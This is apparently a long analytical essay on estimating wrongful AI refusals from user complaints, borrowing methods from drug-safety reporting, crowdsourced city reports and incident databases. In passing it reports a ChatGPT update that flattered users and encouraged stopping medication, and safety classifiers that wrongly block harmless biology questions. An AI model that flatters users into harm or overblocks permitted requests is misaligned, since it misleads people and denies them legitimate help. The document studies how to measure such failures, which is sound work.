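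The second proposition gives an actual rate of harm for a group but needs more information. Let t be how often harmed members of the group report, and f how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate in the whole population. If t is larger than f and the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, the share of the group that was harmed is at least (β − f)/(t − f).

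This is because a group's over-representation rises linearly with the share of the group harmed, from f when nobody is harmed and all reports are false to t when everyone is harmed. Its position between f and t therefore gives the share harmed. In the example that Dai, Gradu and colleagues use, f is 1, t is 2 and the group's over-representation, β, is 1.5. This is halfway between f and t, so the system harmed at least half the group.

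The numbers for refusals would be much less convenient. For Model A, one request in 20,000 leads to a complaint, while one wrongful refusal in 100 does, so t is 200. If there are no false complaints, a group over-represented by a factor of 1.5 has a wrongful refusal rate of at least 1.5/200, or 0.75%. This is correct, since it is 1.5 times Model A's average of 0.5%. But the calculation needed the 1% reporting probability, which nobody would know in practice.

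### Trials on vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first tried their method on a known problem, the increased risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) that Covid-19 vaccines caused among young men. They replayed reports from VAERS, the American vaccine database, that mentioned myocarditis after a Covid-19 vaccine, in the order they had arrived in 2021. They used government vaccination figures for the reference population, which they divided into 29 groups by age and sex.

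Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. With β set at 2, the betting test did so on 23 March, after 61 reports, and a faster but less strictly valid counting test did so on 22 February, after only 34. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed in May, around the time the vaccine became available to 12- to 15-year-olds. The published studies that identified young men as the worst-affected group came later and used more data.

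This is an encouraging result, but the researchers knew in advance to look for myocarditis. They suggest that a database administrator would have known to do so from early case studies. The formal conclusion is also modest. The researchers set β to 2 by assuming that no group files false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. Under that assumption, an alarm proves only that the group's rate of harm is above zero.

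The mortgage experiment was harder. It used about 183,000 loan applications made to three large American lenders in 2019, and counted applicants as harmed if they were turned down despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The data contained no complaints, so Dai, Gradu and colleagues simulated them in three ways. In the first, rejected applicants were more likely to complain if they were in better financial health. In the second, all of them complained. In the third and least favourable, those in worse financial health were more likely to complain, so most complaints came from people with a weaker case. The groups were 115 combinations of race, sex and age.

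The results for the betting test are averages over 100 random orderings of the reports:

| Who reports | Highest group ratio, relative to average | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants in good financial health | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
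| Everyone turned down | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants in poor financial health | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The groups the betting test flagged fared worse, even when most complaints were weak. The fast counting test was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and mostly weak complaints, it raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. Requiring stronger over-representation also takes far more reports. When β was 1.8 and applicants in good financial health did most of the reporting, one of the 100 betting runs raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.

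The column of group ratios is a reason to be cautious about the assumption behind the first proposition. In all three simulations, at least one group's report-to-incidence ratio was more than 25% above the average, even though a person's chance of reporting depended only on their finances. Real groups with the same finances also differ in how willing they are to complain and how well they know how to do it.

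### Which groups of refusals could be compared?

For an AI model, the groups could be languages, topics or professions. They could also be versions of a safety classifier, much as Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine. The natural reference population is each group's share of requests rather than of people, because a programmer who sends 200 requests a day will get more refusals than someone who sends two, even if the filter treats them identically.

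For a whole service, only the developer's logs contain those shares. An outsider can count complaints written in Portuguese, for example, but not requests. A hospital that supplies a model to its staff can log their requests as well as collect their complaints. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) includes such client organisations among the bodies that could run a reporting system, along with developers, government agencies and campaign groups. It also sketches a version for ChatGPT in which users would send OpenAI a transcript with their comments.

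Some groups are also easier to identify in request logs than others. Software can identify the language of a request with very little computation, and can sort requests by topic with some mistakes. Profession is harder to identify because most nurses who use a chatbot, for example, never tell it they are nurses. A nurse who complains may well mention it, so the logs would understate nurses' share of requests and make them look over-represented among complaints.

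The method would work best where the differences are very large. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Suppose biology made up 2% of requests and 60% of complaints, a share thirty times as large. Even if users were five times as likely as average to report a wrongful biology refusal, such refusals would be at least six times as common in biology as on average. A reviewer would first have to remove complaints from virologists whose questions the policy deliberately excludes, since these raise biology's share of complaints without reflecting errors. If a language's share of complaints were only 1.5 times its share of requests, the case would be much weaker, because a modest difference in willingness to complain could explain the whole gap.

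The test can also miss a very bad filter. It compares each group with the average, so if the filter wrongly refuses all groups equally often, and all groups are equally ready to complain, none will stand out.

### Learning from repeated reports

City governments have a similar problem with fallen trees. A neighbourhood that reports few of them may have few, or its residents may not bother to call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, distinguish between these explanations by using cases where several people report the same tree. Their method needs only the reports and the city's records of its response.

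They first prove that the number of distinct incidents reported is not enough to determine how often incidents occur. In the long run, that number is the rate at which incidents occur multiplied by the chance that at least one person reports an incident before it ends. Frequent incidents that are rarely reported can therefore produce the same number as rare incidents that are usually reported, as in the complaint equation.

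Researchers can estimate the reporting rate from repeated reports of the same incident. The first report shows that the incident exists. The researchers then count further reports until the city inspects the tree or a fixed period ends, and divide the total number of further reports by the total time they watched. Suppose they watch three fallen trees for ten days each and count six further reports in total. That is six reports in 30 tree-days, or 0.2 per tree per day, so the first report of a fallen tree takes about five days on average. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, a tree that lies there for ten days has an 86% chance of being reported at least once, and about 14% of such trees never enter the records.

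The number of repeat reports an observer finds depends on when they stop watching. Someone who always stopped just before the second report would find no repeats, however eager the residents were to report.

In New York, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees from 2017 to 2020. The first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For comparable problems with roots, sewers or pavements, the delays were 111 and 221 days. Neighbourhoods with more reported incidents per tree were, if anything, slightly slower to report, so ranking neighbourhoods by counts would have misled the city.

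The researchers could check the method against Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. Predicted and actual delays correlated strongly when averaged over groups of incidents (0.88), but only weakly for individual incidents (0.20). The method is therefore good for comparing kinds of incident but poor for predicting a single case.

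Whether the method could work for refusals depends on what counts as an incident. A single refusal happens to one user, so nobody else can report it. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg say their method doesn't easily handle private incidents such as bed bugs in a flat, but they think it could work for software bugs. A fault in a filter can resemble a software bug. If a classifier blocks basic questions about protein, many people may separately encounter the fault and report it.

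Repeated complaints could help estimate how many faults nobody has reported yet, but the method would still have several problems. Reports have to be independent, but users read about each other's refusals online and test the same prompts themselves. Somebody also has to decide which complaints concern the same fault, and a classifier doesn't come with a list of separate faults. Finally, the method would estimate how many reports a fault attracts per day, which is the number of people who meet it multiplied by the chance that each of them reports it. A fault that blocks 1,000 people a day, of whom 1% complain, produces the same 10 reports as one that blocks 100 people, of whom 10% complain. Turning complaints into a number of wrongful refusals would therefore again require the developer's logs.

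Another technique, capture–recapture, estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose an audit finds 100 wrongful refusals, users complain about 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The audit then found a fifth of the errors that users complained about. If it also found a fifth of all errors, there were 500 in total. This estimate requires the two searches to be independent. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) rejects the technique for social media posts that a platform has wrongly removed, because an obvious mistake is more likely both to provoke an appeal and to strike an auditor as wrong. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Obvious over-refusals would bias the estimate in the same way.

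### What a verified complaint proves

Some conclusions need no assumption about who complains. If a reviewer confirms that a refusal went against the stated policy, that error happened. For some purposes this is enough. In April 2025, users complained online that a ChatGPT update had become sycophantic, even endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after its release, as Dai, Raji and colleagues recount, without needing to know what share of answers was affected.

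Confirmed complaints also set a minimum for the number of errors. If reviewers confirm 500 wrongful refusals, at least 500 occurred. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, develop this reasoning for appeals against removed posts. A biased set of complainants can leave the minimum far below the true number, which makes it less informative but not false. Counting early has the same effect, because later complaints can only raise the minimum.

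The minimum can be enough to disprove a developer's claim. In an invented example, Agarwal and colleagues describe a platform that removes a million posts, promises that at most 3% of removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrong, so the platform missed its target. This conclusion would hold even if up to about 36.2% of the reversals were undeserved, because that would still leave 30,000 genuine errors.

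The argument holds only if each confirmed error is counted once and belongs to the same set of decisions as the total, and if the reviewer applies the original policy to the original evidence. The last condition would matter for Fable 5, because Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules in August 2026. If the system blocked a question in June but would answer it under the August rules, the June block was not necessarily an error.

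Appeals can reveal a very large minimum number of errors. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in two years under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. That suggests close to 50 million mistakes, minus any reversals made because of new evidence or goodwill. The 30% covers only decisions that users chose to challenge, so it is not the platforms' overall error rate.

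The minimum can also be extremely low. After removing duplicates and general commentary, Mengesha and colleagues found three individual cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm for 2025 in one large database of AI incidents, compared with their estimate of 4 million failed conversations about self-harm. The gap is very large, even though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since most of those conversations presumably never led to an injury that a newspaper would report.

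Model A's 500 confirmed complaints in 10 million requests establish an error rate of at least 0.005%, while its true rate is 0.5%. Model B's 800 confirmed complaints in the same number of requests establish a rate of at least 0.008%, while its true rate is 0.1%. Both minimums are correct, but Model B has the higher minimum despite its lower true rate, so the minimums can't be used to rank the models. They also don't set a maximum, so a model with no confirmed complaints could still be wrongly refusing thousands of people a day.

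## What happens to reports when the news covers a problem?

Monthly counts of complaints about a product are comparable only if people stay about equally willing to complain, and news coverage can change that willingness within days. Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity or an official warning rather than an increase in problems.

### An antidepressant on the evening news

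In 2017 Pharmac, the New Zealand government's pharmaceutical agency, switched about 45,000 people taking the antidepressant venlafaxine to a generic version, Enlafax. Three newspaper and online articles in February and April 2018 described patients who felt worse on it. Between September and November, the country's most-watched television news programme ran four items on the subject, some with patient interviews. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports that reached the national monitoring centre each month.

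The centre averaged 6 reports a month before any coverage, 25.5 a month around the time of the articles and 79.25 a month during the television coverage. The average then fell back to 6 a month. Of the 341 reports that arrived between August 2018 and March 2019, 317 came in the four television months and only 24 in the other four.

The drug itself doesn't easily explain this pattern. Patients had switched the year before, and a medicine that began to harm people in September would be unlikely to stop in January.

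MacKrill and colleagues tested the rise with an interrupted time series, a method that compares measurements before and after an event while accounting for the similarity between consecutive months. They estimated that television coverage added 73.25 reports a month. Chance alone would produce a jump that large slightly less than 5% of the time. But the estimate rests on only five months without coverage and four with it, and the researchers had no second drug for comparison, so anything else that happened that September could have contributed. Monthly totals also can't show whether a report arrived just before or just after a broadcast.

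The comparison between television and print is even less certain. The television coverage came second, when some patients had already read the articles. Viewers of one item also heard that more than 200 people had reported reactions, and this news of earlier complaints brought in more.

If the broadcasts shaped what people reported, symptoms mentioned on air should have risen more than others. MacKrill and colleagues compared three of each, choosing symptoms that had been about equally rare beforehand:

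| Symptom | Mentioned on television? | Reports a month before coverage | Reports a month during television coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0.4 | 24 |
| Foggy brain | Yes | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Brain zaps (electric-shock sensations) | Yes | 0 | 7 |
| Dizziness | No | 0.2 | 7 |
| Irritability | No | 0.2 | 4.75 |
| Drug withdrawal syndrome | No | 0.4 | 4.25 |

Suicidal thoughts, a category that included self-harm, stand out, but otherwise the two groups look fairly similar, and dizziness rose as much as brain zaps did. The starting figures are also tiny, since 0.2 a month means one report in five months. Each report also listed more side effects, about 1.2 before the coverage and about 3 during the television months, which would raise the count for every symptom whether or not a broadcast had mentioned it. MacKrill and colleagues accept that television may have made people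 more aware of side effects in general.

The surge has been described as a nocebo response, in which expecting harm produces symptoms. That may explain part of it, but a count of reports doesn't show whether a patient began to feel ill after the broadcast or had felt ill for a year and only then learned that others did too.

### Two thyroid tablets

New Zealand had been through something similar a decade earlier. In 2007 GlaxoSmithKline moved production of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, from Canada to Germany. The active ingredient stayed the same, but the tablet's colour, size, taste and dissolving speed changed. Colloca (2023) recounts in *The Nocebo Effect* that there had been 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, and that more than 1,400 followed in 18 months, roughly a 2,000-fold increase in the yearly rate. MacKrill and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reports rose by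 1,866%, or about 20-fold, after the first television story, which suggests that reports were already rising before television covered the change.

In 2017 the French thyroid tablet Levothyrox also got a new formula, which replaced lactose with mannitol and citric acid. Patients complained of dizziness, cramps, headaches and hair loss, and the French medicines agency received 9,000 reports within 24 days, according to *Levothyroxine*, a post on a forum for specialists who compare drug formulations.

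Karapetiantz, Audeh and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, used software to search about two million posts on French health forums. Posts about Levothyrox rose sharply in August 2017, the same month that patients' reports to the agency did. The same news story can send people both to a forum and to a regulator, so the two increases may not be independent evidence of a problem. Forum posts are also rough evidence. In an earlier check on six other drugs, researchers read 5,149 posts in which the software had found a side effect and judged only a quarter to be proper cases.

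Unlike the venlafaxine surge, this one came within months of a change in the product, so some patients may have been reacting to the new formula. Before the new formula went on sale, 204 healthy volunteers completed a trial in which they took a single large dose of each version. On average, the new tablet exposed the body to 99.3% as much of the hormone as the old one did. The margin of error, 95.6% to 103.2%, was well inside the permitted range of 90% to 111%.

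But an average can hide differences between patients. If half of them absorbed 20% more from the new tablet and half absorbed 20% less, the average would be the same. Both halves might feel unwell, because even a small change in this hormone's concentration can alter its effect, as *Advancing drug safety and mitigating health concerns* explains.

Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019), in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*, therefore reanalysed the trial person by person. According to Nicolas's summary (2019) in *Comment on "Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations"*, more than half of the volunteers fell outside the permitted range. That result is less alarming than it sounds, because each volunteer took each version only once. The trial can't separate a difference between the tablets from ordinary day-to-day variation, and comparing two doses of the old tablet might also have put many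 people outside the range.

In *Authors’ Reply to Castello-Bridoux et al* (2019), the critics claimed only "possible" higher variability within the same person on the new formula. In *Authors’ Reply to Coste et al* (2019), they denied making any claim about the symptoms patients reported. Their aim was to challenge the use of averages to decide whether patients can safely switch. So the reanalysis doesn't show that the new formula made anyone ill, but the original trial doesn't rule it out for a minority. Some of the thousands of reports that followed heavy publicity could still have come from people whose effective dose had changed.

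### What publicity does to patients, and to users

The simplest effect of publicity is that more people report reactions they really had. Many reactions normally go unreported. If 6% reach the regulator and a news story raises that to 12%, reports double without any increase in reactions. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after warnings in 2001. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* suggests that such increases may come from health professionals learning what to look for.

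Publicity can also change what people blame for their symptoms. Headaches and tiredness are common even in people who take no medicine, and someone who has just watched a programme about a tablet they take may blame the tablet for an ordinary headache.

Finally, expecting a symptom can produce it. Colloca describes a trial of aspirin and another drug for heart patients, in which some consent forms mentioned stomach and bowel side effects and others didn't. Patients who had read the warning had a sixfold larger increase in those symptoms and in stopping treatment. In a trial of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin with 10,180 patients, the drug didn't increase muscle complaints during the first five years, when nobody knew who was taking it and who was taking a placebo. Excess complaints appeared only in the three-year follow-up, when patients and doctors knew. Researchers needed a placebo group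 to separate the effect of expectation from the effect of the drug, and a reporting database doesn't have one.

News coverage can certainly lead users to report more real refusal errors. A reader may learn from an article that the notice she saw last week was a filter's mistake, and where to complain about it. Coverage can also lead users to blame the wrong cause, mostly when they can't see what the system did. After Anthropic disclosed that hidden safeguards would weaken some of Fable 5's answers, users could attribute any poor answer from the model to those safeguards, rightly or wrongly.

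Expecting a refusal can't make a safety classifier block a request, because the classifier receives the same text whatever the user has read. But publicity can increase refusals by leading readers to try the published prompt. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 harmless biology questions a week and wrongly blocks 10,000 of them. A newspaper prints one of the blocked questions, and 20,000 readers type it in. Wrongful refusals triple to 30,000 and the error rate rises from 1% to about 2.9%, even though the filter hasn't changed. These refusals are real and will appear in the company's logs.

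News coverage can also drive people away. MacKrill and colleagues cite studies from Britain, Australia and France that linked critical stories about statins to patients stopping the drugs. Users who hear that a model blocks biology questions may take those questions to a competitor, and the number of wrongful refusals would then fall even if the filter had not improved.

### Warnings that changed very little

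The New Zealand cases are dramatic, which is why researchers studied them. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) notes that earlier studies that found such surges generally looked at one drug or one group of drugs. It examined 100 drugs that had been the subject of an FDA alert, and compared reports from the two quarters before the quarter of the alert with reports from the two quarters after it.

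For 43 of the drugs, the researchers could make the same comparison around a "sham alert", a date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and by at least 50% after seven of each. Reports clearly surged for a few drugs, but as a group the real alerts made no visible difference. They also looked at reports of the particular reaction each alert had named. Over four quarters, these typically fell by about 5% after a real alert and rose by 59% after a sham one.

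That last result suggests the sham dates were not a neutral comparison. They fell earlier in each drug's time on the market, when its use was probably growing faster and the reports that later worried the FDA may have been accumulating. The method also leaves out the quarter in which the FDA issued the alert, so it would miss a surge that lasted only a few weeks. Four of the five researchers worked for AdverseEvents, which had its own platform for analysing FDA reports and therefore an interest in those reports being reliable.

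European evidence supports the same conclusion, though it concerns a label rather than a warning. Since 2013 the European Union has published a list of medicines that need extra monitoring. These medicines carry a black triangle, a prompt for patients and professionals to report any suspected reaction. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions*, studied 11 substances for a year before and after they joined the list, adjusting for the number of people taking them. Reporting did not jump immediately for any of them. It rose gradually for two of the five new drugs and declined for three older ones. Packs already in circulation kept their old labels, so the triangle would have reached patients slowly. In a separate survey, one respondent in five misunderstood what the triangle meant.

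An FDA alert and a black triangle may be weak publicity. The first television item about venlafaxine had an audience of about 680,000 in a country of 4.8 million. MacKrill and colleagues think television had more effect than print because viewers saw patients describe their own symptoms. On this evidence, a technical notice from an AI company would probably bring in few extra complaints and a widely shared screenshot of an absurd refusal could bring in thousands, but nobody seems to have measured either effect.

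Even when reports rise after a warning, the warning may not be the reason. In July 2023 the FDA flagged hair loss as a possible effect of a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs that includes semaglutide. *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* (Gupta, Teasell and colleagues, 2026) found 101 American reports of ordinary hair loss on semaglutide for 2023 and 218 for 2024. But reports had already risen from 47 in 2021 to 85 in 2022, and far more people were taking the drug each year.

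### The first two years of a new product

New products attract attention even without a scandal. Drug-safety researchers have long described a Weber effect, in which reports about a new drug rise until about the end of its second year on the market and then fall, supposedly because doctors watch new drugs more closely. If that always happened, comparing a new drug's reports with an old one's would be biased against the new one.

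The evidence for the Weber effect is mixed. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014), also by AdverseEvents staff, analysed 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports climbed at first but generally did not drop after two years, as Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds keep a steady pace* (2014) explained at the time. More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* looked at European reports on three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Reports on nusinersen peaked at the end of the second year, as the Weber effect predicts, but those on the other two drugs did not.

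An early peak in reports can also reflect a real peak in problems. In Japan, researchers followed all patients who took the new drug iguratimod, so their data did not depend on anyone choosing to report a reaction. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures for reducing the incidence of adverse drug reactions* found that reactions were most frequent just after the launch and then declined, and attributed the decline to precautions the company introduced.

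AI models could easily follow the same course. A developer may launch a model with a strict filter and relax it after seeing which harmless requests the filter catches, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5. Complaints would then peak early because errors did. Complaint counts would look the same if curious users tested a new model's limits and lost interest after a month.

### Incident counts built from news stories

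The best-known AI incident databases collect news stories, so a failure that no journalist covers rarely enters them. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, checked how well one of them, the AI Incident Database, tracks self-driving car accidents. They could do this in California because companies that test such cars on its public roads must report every collision within ten days.

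From 2019 to early 2025, the news-based database recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.20. Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first from the news data and then from the state's. The two sets of phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. A news-based database may track serious crashes better than it tracks all collisions, but this one did not show the overall trend.

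They adjust the news counts for delay, use and attention. They estimate how late stories usually appear and shift incidents towards the dates when they happened. They divide the counts by a measure of use, such as miles driven. Then they estimate how much the counts rise and fall with public interest, measured by Google searches, and remove that effect.

They applied this to deepfakes, which are faked images, audio or video of real people. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the corrected series showed a lasting increase from March 2022. That date held up when they varied the model's settings, but there is no official count of deepfakes to check it against. Both corrections are also open to doubt. A real wave of fraud would itself lead people to search Google, so removing the effect of searches may remove part of the real increase. To measure use, they counted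 the stars that people had given eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but stars partly measure popularity.

One announcement can greatly inflate a count of this kind. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for failed chatbot conversations about self-harm, they found entries covering 2 instances in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Almost the whole increase came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. A plot of the totals would make these two entries look like a surge in harm.

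Incident databases also influence the news. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post in which the AI Incident Database declared that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar finding to a "study". If more such stories lead journalists to look for other cases, the next count of incidents will be higher.

### Telling publicity from a real change

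Suppose complaints about wrongful refusals rise tenfold in the week after a newspaper story. Sorting them by the date of the refusal instead of the date of the complaint can help explain the increase. If most of the refusals happened before the story, readers are reporting old errors. If most happened afterwards, the filter may have become stricter, but people may also have become quicker to complain about new errors or started looking for them.

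Drug warnings speed up reporting. Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, measured the delay between a reaction and its report for three drugs before and after an FDA advisory. The median delay fell from 327.5 days to 16 for liver injury from the antibiotic telithromycin, from 173 days to 57 for suicidal behaviour on the stop-smoking drug varenicline, and from 238 days to 87 for pancreatitis on the diabetes drug exenatide. Faster reporting is enough to cause a temporary surge, because reports that would have come in over the following year arrive together with the new ones. Some of the measured drop in delay may not be real, though, because a reaction that happened last month can't yet have been reported a year late.

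Another check uses a category that the suspected change could not have affected. If the story was about biology refusals, complaints about cybersecurity refusals can be the control. If both rise tenfold, people have probably become more willing to complain in general. However, publicity about one problem can also raise reports of others, as the rise in dizziness reports in New Zealand showed. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a "ripple effect", in which attention to one drug raises reports about others in its class. For example, reports of rhabdomyolysis with other statins increased after cerivastatin was withdrawn. Complaints in a control category that closely resembles the publicised problem are therefore likely to rise too, which could hide a real change.

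The best control is the same product with different publicity. Segec and colleagues happened to have one: two medicines, Xgeva and Prolia, contain the same active substance, but only Xgeva received the black triangle. Reporting increased for Xgeva and stayed level for Prolia. For an AI model, the equivalent might be two countries that use the same model with the same filter, when the news story ran in only one of them. If complaints jump in that country alone, the filter is unlikely to be the cause.

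The developer can also check its refusal logs for the same weeks. If blocks per request stayed flat while complaints rose tenfold, the filter probably didn't get stricter. If blocks per request rose, the developer can test whether the filter or the mix of questions changed. It can recalculate the rate without the published prompt and its close variants, or it can run a fixed set of harmless prompts, whose contents readers can't influence, through the live system every day. Each prompt needs many repeats because refusals vary from one attempt to the next.

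These checks would give different results depending on what had happened:

| Cause of the surge | Date of the refusals | Blocks per request in the logs | Refusals of the fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People report old errors | Mostly before the story | Flat | Flat |
| People complain more readily about new errors | Mostly after the story | Flat | Flat |
| Readers try the published prompt | After the story | Up, until the prompt is left out | Flat |
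| The filter became stricter | After the filter changed, perhaps before the story | Up | Up |

Several of these can happen at once, and a launch makes them especially hard to separate. When users protested about Fable 5 in June 2026, the model, its filter and the publicity were all new, so there were no earlier weeks to compare with. A developer in that position can still run a fixed set of prompts through both its previous model and the new one, and keep running them on the new one after the news coverage fades.

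## What do disproportionality statistics measure, and do they work on refusal complaints?

Outsiders can compare complaints with other complaints even without an AI company's request logs. If biology makes up 12% of complaints about one model but 5% of complaints about its rivals, that model may have a particular problem with biology.

Drug-safety researchers call this kind of comparison disproportionality analysis. Bruno Stricker made the first published attempt in 1992, on the antibiotic cefaclor and an allergic illness called serum sickness, according to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024).

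### From complaints to a score

Suppose a database holds 10,000 complaints about refusals, and 1,000 of them concern Model X.

| | Biology | Other topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 120 (a) | 880 (b) | 1,000 |
| Other models | 450 (c) | 8,550 (d) | 9,000 |
| All models | 570 | 9,430 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides a topic's share of the complaints about one model by its share of the complaints about other models. Biology accounts for a/(a + b), or 12%, of the complaints about Model X and c/(c + d), or 5%, of the complaints about other models, so its PRR is 12/5, or 2.4.

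The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds. Model X has 120 biology complaints to 880 others, while the other models have 450 to 8,550. The ROR is (a × d)/(b × c), which here is (120 × 8,550)/(880 × 450), or 2.6. The ROR is always further from 1 than the PRR, but the two are close when the topic makes up a small part of the complaints.

The information component (IC) compares the observed number of complaints with the number expected if model and topic were unrelated. Biology makes up 5.7% of the database, so the expected number of biology complaints among Model X's 1,000 is about 57. R Documentation's *Information component* gives the IC as the base-2 logarithm of the observed number divided by the expected number, after adding 0.5 to each. Model X has 120 biology complaints, so its IC is the base-2 logarithm of 120.5/57.5, or 1.07. An IC of 0 means as many complaints as expected, 1 means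 about twice as many, and 2 means about four times as many.

Cutroneo and colleagues list the thresholds that researchers use most often:

| Measure | Usual threshold | Model X and biology |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 2.4, with a chi-square of 81 |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, and at least 3 reports (sometimes 5) | 2.6, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.2 |
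| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | 1.07, with a lower end of 0.80 |

The chi-square measures how far the table's counts depart from those expected if model and topic were unrelated. The 95% interval is a margin of error that allows for chance. To calculate it for the ROR, researchers take the ROR's natural logarithm, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and exponentiate both results. *Ulcerative colitis reporting across medications* uses this method on American drug reports. The smallest of the four counts, which in the example is the 120 biology complaints about Model X, widens the interval most.

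The combination of Model X and biology passes all three thresholds, so it counts as a signal of disproportionate reporting. The term is deliberately modest because passing the thresholds is only a reason to investigate.

If someone tests enough pairs, many will pass by chance. A database with 50 models and 40 topics has 2,000 pairs. Even if no model had a particular problem with any topic, about 50 pairs would pass the ROR threshold, because the lower end of a 95% interval is too high by chance one time in 40. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug studies, most of which didn't deal adequately with this problem.

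In a very large database, even trivial differences pass the ROR threshold. With 100 times as many complaints, Model X would pass if biology made up 5.25% of complaints about it and 5% of complaints about all other models.

### Why Bayesian methods shrink small counts

Suppose a small model has 100 of the 10,000 complaints, and a rare topic, such as lock-picking, has 10. The expected number of lock-picking complaints about this model is 100 × 10/10,000, or 0.1. If the only such complaints come from three friends who complained together, the observed number is 30 times the expected one. That ratio deserves little trust, because it would have been 20 if one of the friends had not complained.

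Adding 0.5 to both numbers lowers the ratio to 3.5/0.6, or 5.8. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it hardly affects large counts. 300 complaints against 10 expected also give a ratio of 30, but it falls only to 28.6.

The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with an assumption, here that model and topic are unrelated, and revises it as evidence accumulates. Adding 0.5 to each number gives that assumption the weight of half a complaint, so a few reports can't easily overturn it. One or two complaints can never push the lower end of the IC's interval above 0, however few were expected. Another Bayesian method, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, uses the whole database to estimate how strongly to shrink each ratio. Analysts using it usually require the lower end of a 90% interval to be at least 2.

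The ROR has no such protection. If nobody had complained about lock-picking on any other model, c would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. Analysts often avoid this by adding 0.5 to all four cells, but Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, warn that this can inflate the result. With three lock-picking complaints out of 100 for the small model and none out of 9,900 for the rest, the ROR after this correction is about 711, while the shrunken ratio behind the IC is 6.6.

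Shrinkage protects against chance but not bias. If a news story brings in hundreds of extra complaints, adding 0.5 to the count makes almost no difference.

### When reporting habits cancel out

The main attraction of the ROR is that some differences in people's willingness to complain have no effect on it. Once a reviewer has removed complaints about refusals that followed the developer's policy, the complaint count for any model and topic is requests × share wrongly refused × reporting probability. The ROR only multiplies and divides such counts, so it splits into three parts:

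ROR = ratio of requests × ratio of error rates × ratio of reporting probabilities

Each part has the same form as the ROR itself. The ratio of reporting probabilities, for instance, is

(Model X, biology × rival, coding)/(Model X, coding × rival, biology)

when the comparison is with one rival model and one other topic, coding.

Suppose Model X's users report twice as readily as the rival's, whatever the topic, and users of both models report biology refusals twice as readily as coding refusals. The reporting probabilities might then be 4% for biology and 2% for coding on Model X, and 2% for biology and 1% for coding on the rival. These probabilities multiply the ROR by (4 × 1)/(2 × 2) = 1, so they leave it unchanged. The effects cancel whenever the reporting probability is a factor for the model times a factor for the topic, because each factor appears once in the numerator and once in the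 denominator.

One can check this against the Model X table by letting the rival stand for "other models" and coding for "other topics". With those reporting probabilities, the 10,000 complaints came from these wrongful refusals:

| | Biology | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3,000 | 44,000 |
| Rival | 22,500 | 855,000 |

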